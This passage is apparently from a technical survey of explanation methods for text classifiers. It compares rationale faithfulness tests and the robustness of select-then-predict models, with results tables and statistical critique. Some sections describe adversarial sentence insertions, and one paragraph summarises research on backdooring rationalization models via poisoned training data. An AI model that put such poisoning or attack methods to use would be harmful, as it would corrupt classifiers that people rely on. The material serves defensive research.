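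One faithfulness test masks the 10% of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest, recomputes the ranking on the remaining tokens, masks another 10%, and continues until every token is masked. The method's score is the area between the resulting performance curve and the curve for random masking, so a score of zero means the method does no better than random. The table gives results on SST-2. An absolute ranking uses only the size of a token's effect, while a signed ranking also separates tokens that support the prediction from those that count against it.

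| Method | Absolute | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 12.2 | – |
| Gradient times input | 7.1 | −3.7 |
| Integrated gradients (gradients averaged between a blank and the real input) | 13.7 | 31.8 |
| Leave-one-out (mask one token at a time) | 16.6 | 51.6 |
| Beam search for the best masking order | – | 56.4 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that methods based on masking are the most faithful. Much of their advantage comes from using signed scores, since masking only the tokens that support the predicted label can push the classifier towards the opposite one. When tokens are ranked by absolute score, leave-one-out leads integrated gradients by only 2.9 points. Masking methods also resemble the test, and beam search directly optimises the test score, which explains some of their success.

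These guarantees require training the classifier this way from the start. The method also relies on models pretrained with a mask token, such as BERT and RoBERTa, and does not apply directly to models that generate text from left to right.

*F-Fidelity* (2024) also uses fine-tuning to reduce the unfamiliar-input problem and reports better results than earlier tests on several types of data. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) applies soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness to hate-speech classifiers. These weaken each token according to its score, so the tester doesn't have to choose a cut-off. But if one method's scores average 0.8 and another's average 0.1, soft sufficiency keeps far more of the text for the first. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adjusts for this by controlling how much information each method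 is expected to retain. This makes the comparison fairer, but whether the altered text is familiar to the classifier is a separate problem.

### Higher scores on data the model handles worse

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested attribution methods on BERT classifiers in-domain and out-of-domain, and found that normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness were often higher out-of-domain. They had expected the scores to fall. Scores that measured only the quality of an explanation would probably be lower on data the classifier handles less well.

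The next table shows scores for a classifier trained on Yelp. Scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, and DeepLift compares the network's activations with those for a blank input. The number in brackets is the score for randomly ranked tokens. Higher is better for both measures.

| Test data | Classifier's F1 | Sufficiency, scaled attention | Comprehensiveness, DeepLift |
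|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 96.9 | 0.32 (0.23) | 0.16 (0.12) |
| SST | 86.8 | 0.45 (0.41) | 0.21 (0.17) |
| IMDB | 88.6 | 0.34 (0.18) | 0.23 (0.19) |

DeepLift's lead over random tokens is 0.04 on all three datasets, although it seems to explain the classifier better on unfamiliar reviews. Scaled attention has its highest sufficiency on SST, where its lead over random tokens is smallest. Much of the apparent improvement comes from how the classifier's output changes when any words are removed, regardless of which ones.

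Random tokens sometimes scored higher than tokens selected by an attribution method. For a classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of pantry products, comprehensiveness was 0.27 for random tokens, 0.25 for DeepLift and 0.22 for attention. Scaled attention reached 0.51 in the same test, so the scores can still be used to distinguish a strong method from a weak one.

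Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting an attribution method out-of-domain only if it beats random tokens, and treating a larger lead as a sign of greater faithfulness. This check catches the worst errors with little extra work. It doesn't fully resolve the objection that the classifier is being tested on unfamiliar inputs, because it may react differently to a few scattered random words than to a few emotional ones.

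Comparing scores with those for random tokens also helps when the classifier's training changes. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement and Explanation Guided Training*, trained BERT-style classifiers to resist small changes in their input and to match their attention to attribution scores. On SST, this training raised DeepLift's comprehensiveness from 0.25 to 0.52, but raised the score for random tokens only from 0.19 to 0.22. When the SST model was tested on Yelp, the training lowered the sufficiency of scaled attention from 0.56 to 0.51 but increased its lead over random tokens from 0.24 to 0.27. The attribution methods stayed the same, so these scores depend on the classifier as well as the attribution method.

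Chrysostomou and Aletras also checked whether sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores predict which attribution method works best in FRESH, the pipeline that trains a new classifier on the selected tokens. For each of 18 pairs of training and test data, they correlated the methods' scores on each measure with FRESH's F1. The correlations ranged from −0.67 to 0.97, and only 4 of 36 were statistically significant. With five attribution methods per pair, even a correlation of 0.87 was not significant, so the test could easily miss a real relationship. Still, the results give no reason to use either score to predict how well FRESH will perform.

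### Agreement with people

ERASER scores agreement with human rationales separately. One measure divides the number of tokens two spans share by the number in at least one of them, and counts the spans as a match if the result is above 0.5. If annotators marked "gorgeous ruby red" in the earlier beer sentence, "ruby red" scores 2/3 and matches, while "pours a gorgeous ruby" scores 2/5 and does not. For methods that rank tokens, ERASER uses the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the method ranks the tokens annotators marked near the top.

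Agreement with people can contradict the deletion tests. On Movie Reviews, attention agreed with people better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280), but LIME had higher comprehensiveness. On Evidence Inference, attention scored 0.506 for agreement and LIME scored 0.014, although attention did no better than random tokens in the deletion tests. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people reach their goal, and argues that no single measure is enough for every use.

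Legal experts judged the extracted rationales particularly harshly in Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification*. The study compared two ways of extracting rationales for the predictions of a BERT model for legal text, which was trained to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation and reached an F1 of 0.77. MaRC, described earlier, optimises a mask for each text. ISR tries several attribution methods and rationale lengths on each text and keeps the combination with the largest effect on the prediction.

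| Rationales | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | Cases in which the expert rejected them on both criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | not judged |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |

The expert reviewed ten cases in which the court had found a violation, all concerning the right to a fair trial or to private and family life. For each case, the expert saw only the extracted passages and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that one had occurred. Many of the passages were unreadable fragments such as "stated that, based" or strings of dates and section numbers. Another expert, who marked passages by hand, chose whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them. MaRC's passages contained more tokens in total than the human ones (5,183 against 3,959), so length doesn't explain the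 difference.

MaRC's high faithfulness scores are less impressive because its masks are optimised for almost exactly what sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure. When Namazov and colleagues used ROAR instead, ISR did better than MaRC, and plain attention did best. They also tested whether three older open-weight language models could replace the expert. The best agreement was a kappa of 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71, which is too uncertain to rely on.

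With one expert judging ten cases, the rejection rates are rough, but the fragments are plainly useless as legal reasons. They may still be faithful, since the classifier may really be relying on dates and section numbers, much as the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting". They could also be words that happen to affect the prediction when most of the judgment is missing. Neither the expert's verdict nor a high sufficiency score from a classifier never trained on masked text can distinguish these two possibilities.

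## Are select-then-predict models more robust?

The usual reason to expect select-then-predict models to handle unfamiliar or distracting text better is that unselected words can't mislead the predictor. If it receives only "lackluster", for example, the word "performances" can't affect its prediction. But selection could also make these models less robust. If a selector trained on restaurant reviews picks the wrong words from a film review, the predictor has no other words to use, whereas a full-text model still receives the whole review.

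Two studies from 2022 tested this. Chrysostomou and Aletras applied trained models to reviews from other sources, while Chen and colleagues kept the source the same and inserted a distracting sentence into each text.

### Twelve transfers to new data

Chrysostomou and Aletras used two groups of three datasets. The first group, SST, IMDB and Yelp, has positive and negative labels. The second group, Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry products and musical instruments, also has a neutral label. They trained each model on one dataset and tested it on the other two in its group without further training, which gives 12 transfers. The scores are macro F1, averaged over five random seeds. Macro F1 gives every class equal weight, which matters for the Amazon data because 94% of the digital-music test reviews are positive.

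The study compared each select-then-predict model with a full-text model of the same type. FRESH used BERT, and HardKuma used LSTMs because a version with BERT did no better. The table shows FRESH with scaled attention, which was usually its best way of scoring tokens. An asterisk marks a difference from the full-text model that Chrysostomou and Aletras found statistically significant.

| Trained on → tested on | Full-text LSTM | HardKuma | Full-text BERT | FRESH |
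|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST → IMDB | 71.9 | 65.7 | 84.3 | 81.8* |
| SST → Yelp | 68.7 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| IMDB → SST | 77.5 | 73.6* | 85.8 | 80.9* |
| IMDB → Yelp | 41.0 | 47.2 | 91.0 | 87.8* |
| Yelp → SST | 80.4 | 72.4* | 86.8 | 59.3* |
| Yelp → IMDB | 84.5 | 73.3* | 88.6 | 78.0* |
| Music → instruments | 54.2 | 53.3 | 61.2 | 58.0 |
| Music → pantry | 55.3 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 59.1* |
| Pantry → music | 50.9 | 51.0 | 59.5 | 57.7 |
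| Pantry → instruments | 55.9 | 57.4 | 64.5 | 63.8 |
| Instruments → music | 54.3 | 53.7 | 61.3 | 60.0 |
| Instruments → pantry | 61.1 | 59.5 | 68.2 | 64.5* |

HardKuma did not differ significantly from its full-text model in 9 of the 12 transfers, and FRESH did not differ significantly from its own in 5. Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that select-then-predict models perform comparably to full-text models on new domains, though whether FRESH does depends heavily on how it scores tokens.

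If selection made a classifier more robust, its disadvantage relative to a full-text model should shrink or disappear on unfamiliar data. HardKuma scored an average of 2.6 points below the full-text LSTM on data from the training source and 2.2 points below it on new data. This small improvement depends on the transfer from IMDB to Yelp, where HardKuma scored 47.2 and the LSTM scored 41.0. Both scores are below chance, which is about 50 because Yelp's labels are evenly balanced. BERT scored 91.0 on the same transfer, so the reviews weren't too hard to classify. Without this transfer, HardKuma's average disadvantage on new data rises to 2.9 points. FRESH's disadvantage grew from 2.9 points on familiar data to 5.4 on new data.

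### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "equal"

A t-test checks whether random variation between runs could plausibly produce a gap as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good. When the runs vary a lot, the test can fail to detect even a very large gap.

From SST to IMDB, HardKuma averaged 65.7 with a standard deviation of 15.1, while the full-text LSTM averaged 71.9 with a standard deviation of 0.9. With five runs each, the standard error of the difference is

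√(15.1²/5 + 0.9²/5) ≈ 6.8

In an ordinary two-sample t-test with this many runs, a gap must exceed about 2.3 standard errors to be significant, which here is almost 16 points. HardKuma's loss of 6.2 points is therefore not significant, but even a loss of 15 points wouldn't be. The 95% confidence interval runs from 22 points worse than the full-text model to 9 points better. The share of each IMDB review that HardKuma selected was just as unstable, averaging 39.5% with a standard deviation of 33.5 points between runs.

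The Amazon results are much steadier. A gap of 1.5 to 2.6 points, depending on the transfer, would have been significant, and HardKuma was never more than 1.6 points from the full-text model. This is fairly good evidence that the two perform about equally, but not that HardKuma is more robust. Compared with their scores on familiar data, the full-text model lost 6 to 17 points on these transfers and HardKuma lost 7 to 16.

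Three of FRESH's five non-significant results are doubtful, because they would be significant losses under an ordinary two-sample t-test on the published averages and standard deviations. These losses are 3.2 points from music to instruments, 1.8 from pantry to music and 1.3 from instruments to music. Even by the published tests, select-then-predict models have ten significant losses and no significant gains in the 24 comparisons.

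### Short fragments and the wrong words

The largest drop in the table is FRESH's, from 86.8 to 59.3 when trained on Yelp and tested on SST. The scores barely varied between runs, so the drop can't be due to an unlucky seed.

Rationale length may partly explain this loss. On new data, FRESH extracted the percentage of text set for the test dataset. Yelp reviews average 154 words, and the predictor had trained on 10% of each review, or about 15 words. On SST's short sentences, it had to classify 20% of each sentence, or three or four words. FRESH's next largest loss was from Yelp to IMDB, where the rationales shrank from about 15 words to five.

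The other transfers fit this explanation. Across the 12 transfers, FRESH scored an average of 8.9 points below full-text BERT in the six where fragments became shorter and 1.9 points below in the six where they became longer. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this pattern is only suggestive.

When trained on Yelp and tested on IMDB, HardKuma scored 73.3 against 84.5. Rationale length doesn't explain the loss, because HardKuma sets its own length and kept about 11 words per review on both datasets. Chrysostomou and Aletras suspect that training on 476,000 Yelp reviews led the model to select words specific to that domain.

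One of their examples is a line from a film review, "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior". Models trained on film reviews gave the most weight to "funny", but a model trained on Yelp gave the most to "behavior", which is more relevant to restaurants. A predictor that received only "behavior" would have no evidence that the line was praise. A full-text model might also give "behavior" too much weight, but it would still receive "funny", which could correct the mistake. These weights come from the attention scores that FRESH uses, so they only illustrate what may have gone wrong in HardKuma.

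The way FRESH selected tokens from their scores sometimes affected its performance more than the change of domain did. When FRESH was trained on IMDB and tested on Yelp, with integrated gradients as the scoring method, it reached 69.1 by keeping the highest-scoring individual tokens and 87.0 by keeping the highest-scoring run of adjacent tokens. With scaled attention, keeping adjacent tokens usually worked slightly worse than keeping individual ones.

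These models' confidence was also less reliable when they failed. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between how confident a classifier is and how often it is right. When models were trained on Yelp and tested on SST, this error was 8.5 points for full-text BERT and 33.5 for FRESH. When they were trained on Yelp and tested on IMDB, it was 5.0 for the full-text LSTM and 19.1 for HardKuma. The confidence score shown with a short rationale would therefore give a user little idea of how likely the prediction was to be wrong.

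### A sentence that doesn't belong

Chen and colleagues tested a more direct version of the argument for selection, which is that a selector can drop an irrelevant sentence that a full-text model has to process. They compared two select-then-predict models, the information-bottleneck method and SPECTRA, with a full-text model. All of the models used BERT, and none was trained on the inserted sentences.

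The five tasks were FEVER, MultiRC, beer reviews (the look rating), hotel reviews (the cleanliness rating) and SQuAD, in which a model finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. The selectors chose whole sentences for FEVER, MultiRC and SQuAD, and single tokens for the reviews. Chen and colleagues tried three kinds of inserted text:

- a string of random words from the task's vocabulary
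- a random sentence from Wikipedia
- a sentence written to mislead the model without changing the correct answer

For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", the misleading sentence was "Jason Bourne was unmarried." For a favourable beer review, it was "The tea looks horrible."

Random words and Wikipedia sentences lowered scores by only one or two points, even for the full-text model. The misleading sentences lowered them far more. The next table shows each score before and after the insertion, with the drop in brackets. The scores are accuracy, except for SQuAD, which uses F1. Each score after insertion is the average of two results, one with the sentence inserted at the start and one with it at the end.

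| Task | Full text | Information bottleneck | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 (12.8) | 87.8 → 82.6 (5.2) | 84.0 → 76.5 (7.5) |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 (7.7) | 65.4 → 63.6 (1.8) | 63.8 → 63.3 (0.5) |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 (28.1) | 77.1 → 56.5 (20.6) | 65.5 → 45.5 (20.0) |
| Beer | 93.8 → 59.5 (34.3) | 93.8 → 88.0 (5.8) | 95.4 → 89.7 (5.7) |
| Hotel | 99.5 → 79.3 (20.2) | 94.0 → 59.3 (34.7) | 94.5 → 51.3 (43.2) |

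The beer result is the best evidence for selection in either study. All three models started at about the same level, but the full-text model fell below 68.9%, the score from always choosing the more common label. The select-then-predict models lost less than six points.

The other results are less favourable than the drops suggest. The select-then-predict models had smaller drops in eight of the ten comparisons, but they scored higher than the full-text model after the insertion in only five. On SQuAD, they lost fewer points because they started much lower, and still finished below the full-text model. On MultiRC, always giving the more common answer scores 54.8%, so a model that starts at 63.8% can drop only 9 points before it does no better than that.

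### Why the order reversed on hotel reviews

The full-text model was the most robust on hotel reviews. To find out why, Chen and colleagues counted how often the information-bottleneck selector kept the adjective in the inserted sentence.

| Reviews | Inserted sentence | Adjectives | How often the selector kept the adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel cleanliness | "My car is …" | dirty, clean | 98.5% |
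| Hotel cleanliness | "My car is …" | old, new | 50% |
| Beer look | "The tea is …" | horrible, fabulous | 20.5% |

A selector for hotel cleanliness learns to look for the words "dirty" and "clean." In one example, a guest calls the room clean and praises the breakfast and staff, but the sentence "My car is very filthy" has been added to the start of the review. The information-bottleneck model classified the review as negative.

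Selection can make this kind of mistake worse by removing context. A full-text model receives "car" along with "filthy", so it might recognize that the complaint isn't about the hotel. If the selector keeps only "filthy", the predictor has no information about what was filthy. On average, the selector kept only 18.4% of the words in the inserted sentences, or about one word in a sentence of five, but it often kept the word that caused the mistake.

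The protection on beer reviews also depended on the wording of the inserted sentence. Inserting "The carpet looks really ugly" or "The carpet looks really beautiful" lowered the information-bottleneck model's score from 93.8 to 83.1, nearly twice the loss in the main test. The full-text model's score fell to 61.6, so selection still helped a great deal. But the hotel results show that selection can make a model less robust than the full-text model if the inserted sentence contains words the selector tends to select.

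### Where the sentence stands

The position of the inserted sentence can matter as much as its wording. On SQuAD, the information-bottleneck model scored 77.1 on the original passages, 72.1 with a misleading sentence at the end, and 40.9 with one at the start. The main results give only the average of the last two scores, 56.5. On FEVER and MultiRC, selectors were also more likely to keep an inserted sentence when it was near the beginning of a text. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models had learned where useful sentences tend to appear in the training data.

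On FEVER, they also checked how accuracy depended on what the selector kept when the inserted sentence came first.

| What the selector kept | Share of texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence but not the inserted sentence | 32% | 91.1% |
| Both | 34% | 83.3% |
| Neither | 12% | 77.7% |
| The inserted sentence but not the evidence | 22% | 73.6% |

The selector therefore passed on the misleading sentence in 56% of the texts. Accuracy was highest when the selector worked as intended, which happened in only about a third of cases. Some texts may be easier both to select from and to classify, so the differences in accuracy don't measure the effect of selection alone.

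### Training a selector to skip sentences

Chen and colleagues trained selectors to drop inserted sentences, since this protects the predictor. Their method, augmented rationale training, inserts two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and penalizes the selector for giving them a high probability. It can be used without knowing what kind of misleading sentence will appear later.

They tried the method on the ordinary information-bottleneck model and on two models also trained on human rationales. As a side task, the full-text model in the table learned to mark the rationale, but its classifier still received every sentence. The table shows how much a misleading sentence lowered accuracy, first without the additional training and then with it.

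| Model | FEVER | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck | 5.2 → 0.6 | 1.8 → 0.3 |
| Information bottleneck with human rationales | 8.8 → 3.9 | 5.0 → 4.6 |
| Full text with human rationales | 14.8 → 13.1 | 7.5 → 4.5 |

These drops are differences between the published accuracies. Chen and colleagues report smaller drops of 4.2 and 0.7 for the information-bottleneck model without the additional training, but these match neither the accuracies listed beside them nor the paper's main results.

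The method nearly eliminated the information-bottleneck model's drop on FEVER and hardly changed its accuracy on the original texts. The share of FEVER texts in which the selector kept the misleading sentence fell from 56% to 9%. This is surprisingly good, because random Wikipedia sentences are unrelated to the claim, while the misleading sentences closely resemble it.

The full-text model gained much less on FEVER, which suggests that removing the sentence is important. Its apparent gain on MultiRC came mostly from a 2.2-point drop in accuracy on the original texts, while its accuracy on the altered texts rose by only 0.8 points. Chen and colleagues report this training only for tasks in which the selector chooses whole sentences, and not for hotel reviews, where a selector would have to learn to ignore "filthy" when it describes a car but not when it describes a room.

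### How much of the gain comes from selection?

A full-text model can also learn to ignore misleading sentences by training on texts that contain them. In *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) compared this simpler defence with a trained selector. They changed the names, numbers and other important words in each claim or question to make a misleading sentence, then inserted it at a random position in the text.

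The full-text and select-then-predict models were both trained on the original and altered texts, but the selectors in the select-then-predict models were also given labels showing which words were part of the inserted sentence. The next table gives scores on altered test texts. For SQuAD, people had rewritten the test sentences to make them more natural.

| Model and task | Full text, ordinary training | Full text, trained on altered texts | Selector trained to drop the inserted words |
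|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MultiRC | 62.6 | 61.6 | 66.2 |
| BERT, FEVER | 78.9 | 84.8 | 87.7 |
| BERT, SQuAD | 62.8 | 80.4 | 83.1 |
| RoBERTa, MultiRC | 76.5 | 82.9 | 85.1 |
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 83.0 | 92.7 | 93.4 |
| RoBERTa, SQuAD | 81.0 | 90.4 | 91.4 |

The trained selector did best in all six cases and beat ordinary training by 10.4 points on average. Training a full-text model on altered texts alone gained 8.0 of those points, and the selector added the other 2.4. Using ten altered copies of each training text instead of one clearly helped only BERT on MultiRC, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the remaining gap. The select-then-predict models used two networks where the full-text models used one, and the extra capacity may account for some of that gap.

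These selectors also lost the benefit of a short explanation, because they kept between 96% and 99.7% of the ordinary text. On MultiRC and FEVER, they let through at most 6% of the inserted words. On SQuAD, where the selectors had not seen the human-rewritten sentences before, they let through 28% with BERT and 16% with RoBERTa. Such a selector works as a filter against one known type of distraction, but Zhang and colleagues point out that they had not tested it on unknown types.

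### A stable prediction with a different rationale

Accuracy can also stay the same while the rationale changes. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, looked for text insertions that have this effect. They tested five select-then-predict designs, including the information-bottleneck method, SPECTRA and FR, on five datasets. To separate this effect from changes in the prediction, they measured rationale changes only on texts where the prediction stayed the same.

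All five designs were vulnerable. Their selectors tended to drop words they had previously kept and choose inserted words or other meaningless tokens instead. Neither using BERT in place of a smaller recurrent network nor training on human rationales prevented this. Training the models to keep their predictions stable on altered texts did not reliably stabilise their rationales.

Position mattered here too, but in the opposite direction from Chen and colleagues' experiments. Insertions near the end of a text had the greatest effect on Movie Reviews and MultiRC, possibly because the evidence in those datasets tends to come late. A test that inserts text in only one place could therefore badly underestimate the problem.

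Someone who monitored only accuracy would not notice such a change. The prediction may stay correct because the selector still keeps one or two useful words among the meaningless ones, or because the predictor is responding to a learned code, as in the degenerate models described earlier. In either case, a user who reads the rationale gets a worse account of the evidence in the text.

### Older models and missing replications

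These experiments used LSTMs, BERT and RoBERTa, which are now several generations old. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no replication of either 2022 comparison on newer encoders, so it is unclear whether the differences would have the same size, or even the same direction, today.

Recent work covers related questions. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) adapts select-then-predict training to several pretrained models but leaves robustness to adversarial text for future research. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) tests models on many unfamiliar datasets, but these models generate free-form explanations and don't discard any of the input. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* tests a different method across domains, in which a full-text model's attention is trained on human rationales. The models tested include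 ModernBERT, a newer encoder.

*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) compares BERT and RoBERTa with Qwen and Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters. Explanations for the larger models changed 73% less often on average when the text was altered, but the study does not test whether passing only selected tokens to a predictor makes its predictions more robust.

*Backdooring Rationalization* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent experiment on select-then-predict models, though it still uses BERT and a small recurrent network. It found that selectors filtered out much of the effect of ordinary tampering with the training data, but not of tampering designed to defeat them.

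## Does hiding tokens during training make a classifier more robust?

A classifier that has tokens hidden only during training still sees the full text at test time, so a bad selection can't remove words it needs then. Methods differ mainly in how they choose which tokens to hide, so it is important to compare them with hiding tokens at random. In the text experiments that make this comparison, hiding carefully chosen tokens has only a modest and uncertain advantage when the classifier is applied to new domains.

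### Hiding tokens at random

Xu, Bowen and Taheri (2025), in *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification*, replace each token with a mask token with probability p every time the model processes a training text. Averaged over all the ways of masking a text, the gradient is

E[∇L] = Σ P(c) ∇L_c

where c is one pattern of masked tokens, P(c) is its probability, and L_c is the loss on the text masked that way. Xu and colleagues compare this to dropout and argue that it works like training an ensemble of models. But the equation holds for any random change to the training data. It shows that training minimises the average loss over damaged copies of the text, not that the resulting model will generalise better. A longer derivation assumes that masked and complete texts produce about the same gradients on average, which is only plausible if masking hardly affects the model.

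Random masking also treats relevant and spurious words alike. With p = 0.1, it hides "performances" but not "excellent" in 9% of passes over "The performances were excellent", and does the reverse in another 9%. The model learns to rely on "excellent" in the first case and on "performances" in the second. This should help when a new text lacks a familiar word, but there is no reason to expect it to help when a spurious word is present.

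The experiments used text that mixes two languages. For sentiment classification of Spanish-English text, masking 10% of tokens raised F1 from 51.0 to 52.7 for multilingual BERT, from 49.2 to 54.0 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 52.0 to 53.2 for TinyLlama-1.1B. Masking half the tokens lowered F1 to 45.7 for Qwen and 43.1 for TinyLlama, but gave multilingual BERT its best score, 53.3.

In the only transfer test, models trained to label the language of each word in Spanish-English text were tested on Nepali-English text. Masking 10% of tokens raised F1 by about two points for two models and made no difference for Qwen. Xu and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between runs. They say in their abstract that masking beats standard regularisation techniques, but their results don't compare it with any other technique.

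### Hiding keywords

*MASKER* (Moon, Mo and colleagues, 2020) chooses which words to hide. Its example is a topic classifier that recognises the class "Apple" by the word "apple". This classifier would wrongly assign "I ate an apple this morning" to that class and might miss a story about Tim Cook that never names the company.

Their method first trains an ordinary classifier and adds up the attention that each word receives across the training set. The words with the highest totals become keywords, ten per class, so a two-class sentiment task has 20. Training then adds two losses to the usual one:

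- **Reconstruction.** Hide each keyword with 50% probability and have the model guess the hidden words from their context.
- **Low confidence.** Hide each of the other words with 90% probability and train the classifier to give every class the same probability.

If "excellent" is a keyword, the reconstruction loss trains the model to predict it from "The performances were". The low-confidence loss trains the model to predict the label with low confidence when almost nothing but "excellent" is left, although that word alone is a good reason to predict a positive label.

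The table gives BERT's accuracy on unfamiliar reviews, averaged over five runs. "Random" means that randomly chosen words took the place of the keywords.

| Trained on → tested on | Plain BERT | Reconstruction, random | Reconstruction, keywords | Low confidence, random | Low confidence, keywords | Full MASKER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB → SST-2 | 85.9 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 87.7 | 88.0 |
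| IMDB → food | 92.9 | 90.5 | 92.0 | 90.3 | 90.4 | 93.6 |
| SST-2 → IMDB | 85.7 | 86.6 | 87.8 | 87.2 | 84.9 | 88.4 |
| SST-2 → food | 87.6 | 78.0 | 90.1 | 85.9 | 87.2 | 89.2 |
| Food → SST-2 | 67.6 | 78.8 | 75.6 | 79.5 | 75.8 | 80.0 |
| Food → IMDB | 77.3 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 84.6 | 82.1 | 85.6 |
| Average | 82.8 | 84.3 | 85.4 | 85.7 | 84.7 | 87.5 |

MASKER helps, particularly for models trained on food reviews, but the choice of keywords explains little of the gain there. When these models were tested on SST-2, the full method gained 12.4 points, while using random words instead of keywords, with only the low-confidence loss, gained 11.9. With the reconstruction loss, keywords did better than random words on average only because of the transfer from SST-2 to food reviews. Moon and colleagues did not test random words with both losses, so it is unclear how much of the full method's average of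 87.5 depends on choosing the right words.

The keywords mattered more for recognising texts from outside the training classes. On a set of Amazon product categories, the detection score (AUROC, where 50 is chance) was 80.6 without masking, at most 81.5 with random words and 85.5 with full MASKER.

### Hiding what the model relied on

*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar method for images. It trains a classifier, computes a heat map of the regions that contributed most to each prediction, blacks out those regions, and trains for one more epoch on the altered images. Training for more than one extra epoch, or at a high learning rate, made the model lose useful features.

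They hide these regions "whether they are spurious or not", because a model that can use several clues should cope better when one is missing. They also prove that if training always finds the simplest model that fits the data, the model trained on masked images must be at least as complex as the original, because training would otherwise have found the simpler model the first time. But the clue a model learns after masking could be spurious too. For example, a review classifier that can't use "performances" might learn to use "leads".

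MaskTune performed strongly on images. In a set of celebrity photographs, only 0.85% of the training images showed blond men, so a model could use gender to guess hair colour. MaskTune raised worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature that the model handles worst) from 47.2% to 78.0%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 91.3%. On handwritten digits with a small blue square in the corner of some images, MaskTune did far better than masking random areas. A square in a corner is easy to remove without damaging the digit, but hiding the word a sentiment classifier relies on most may remove the sentiment itself. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues leave sentiment analysis to future work.

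Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, apply a related idea to text. They train BERT, use integrated gradients to find the three tokens in each text that contributed most to the correct label, and treat those as shortcut tokens. They then train a new BERT model on

loss = classification loss + λ · JSD(output for full text, output for masked text)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. If the model gives the positive label a probability of 0.95 for the full text and 0.60 for the masked text, the divergence is 0.097.

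The model can make its predictions on the full and masked text agree by becoming less confident about the full text or more confident about the masked text. The classification loss penalizes lower confidence in the correct label, so training favors raising confidence on the masked text. This is the intended effect when the hidden word is "performances", but when it is "excellent", training may instead teach the model to predict a positive label from "performances".

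Li and colleagues recognise this danger and use "excellent" as their example. They mask more often when a small second classifier can confidently predict a label from the three tokens alone. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because "excellent" also predicts the label well. The small classifier reached 97% accuracy on MNLI examples, far above the 84.5% that BERT reached on unseen MNLI examples with the full text. This is probably because its test examples came from the first BERT model's training data and the correct label had guided the choice of tokens. The small classifier's confidence is therefore weak evidence that a text contains a shortcut.

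The next table gives accuracy on ordinary test data and on harder sets, several of which researchers built to defeat known shortcuts.

| Test data | Plain BERT | Always mask | Mask according to the small classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.5 |
| HANS | 62.4 | 67.4 | 68.6 |
| MNLI-hard | 77.0 | 78.0 | 78.8 |
| FEVER | 85.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| FEVER Symmetric 1 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 59.2 |
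| FEVER Symmetric 2 | 63.1 | 64.9 | 66.4 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 91.0 | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| PAWS | 33.5 | 41.2 | 41.8 |

Selective masking improved accuracy on all five harder sets and barely reduced it on ordinary data. On PAWS, a two-class task, accuracy was still below 50%. An older method that gives less weight to examples a biased model classifies easily reached 57.4 on PAWS, but only 85.2 on QQP. Li and colleagues did not try masking three random tokens, so the gains could come partly from training on incomplete text.

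### Penalising high attribution

Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, find the influential tokens while the classifier is still training. Their method, AGM, computes a score for each token from h, the token's vector in RoBERTa's final layer:

a = sum of the entries of (∇L ⊙ h)

where ∇L is the gradient of the classification loss with respect to h, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. AGM flags the tokens whose scores are above the 75th percentile for that text, ignoring sign, and adds a penalty equal to 0.1 times the average of their squared scores.

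AGM has an optional step that replaces the flagged tokens with words a language model suggests. If the predicted label stays the same, a contrastive loss pulls the classifier's internal vectors for the two versions together. Harkare and colleagues recommend leaving this step out because it didn't improve the average result. Without it, AGM hides no tokens, despite its name, and only penalises the classifier for depending on the flagged ones.

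AGM penalizes words with high attribution, but high attribution shows only that the model uses a word, not whether it should. Suppose the four words of "The performances were excellent" have scores of 0.05, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.9. The top quarter is one word, "excellent", and the penalty is 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081. AGM would discourage the model from using the most relevant word and would not penalize "performances". In a 200-word review it would flag about 50 words, probably including both words like "excellent" and words like "performances". The rule also flags about a quarter of the tokens in every text, even if none of them is spurious, and doesn't take into account whether a word's link to the label differs between domains.

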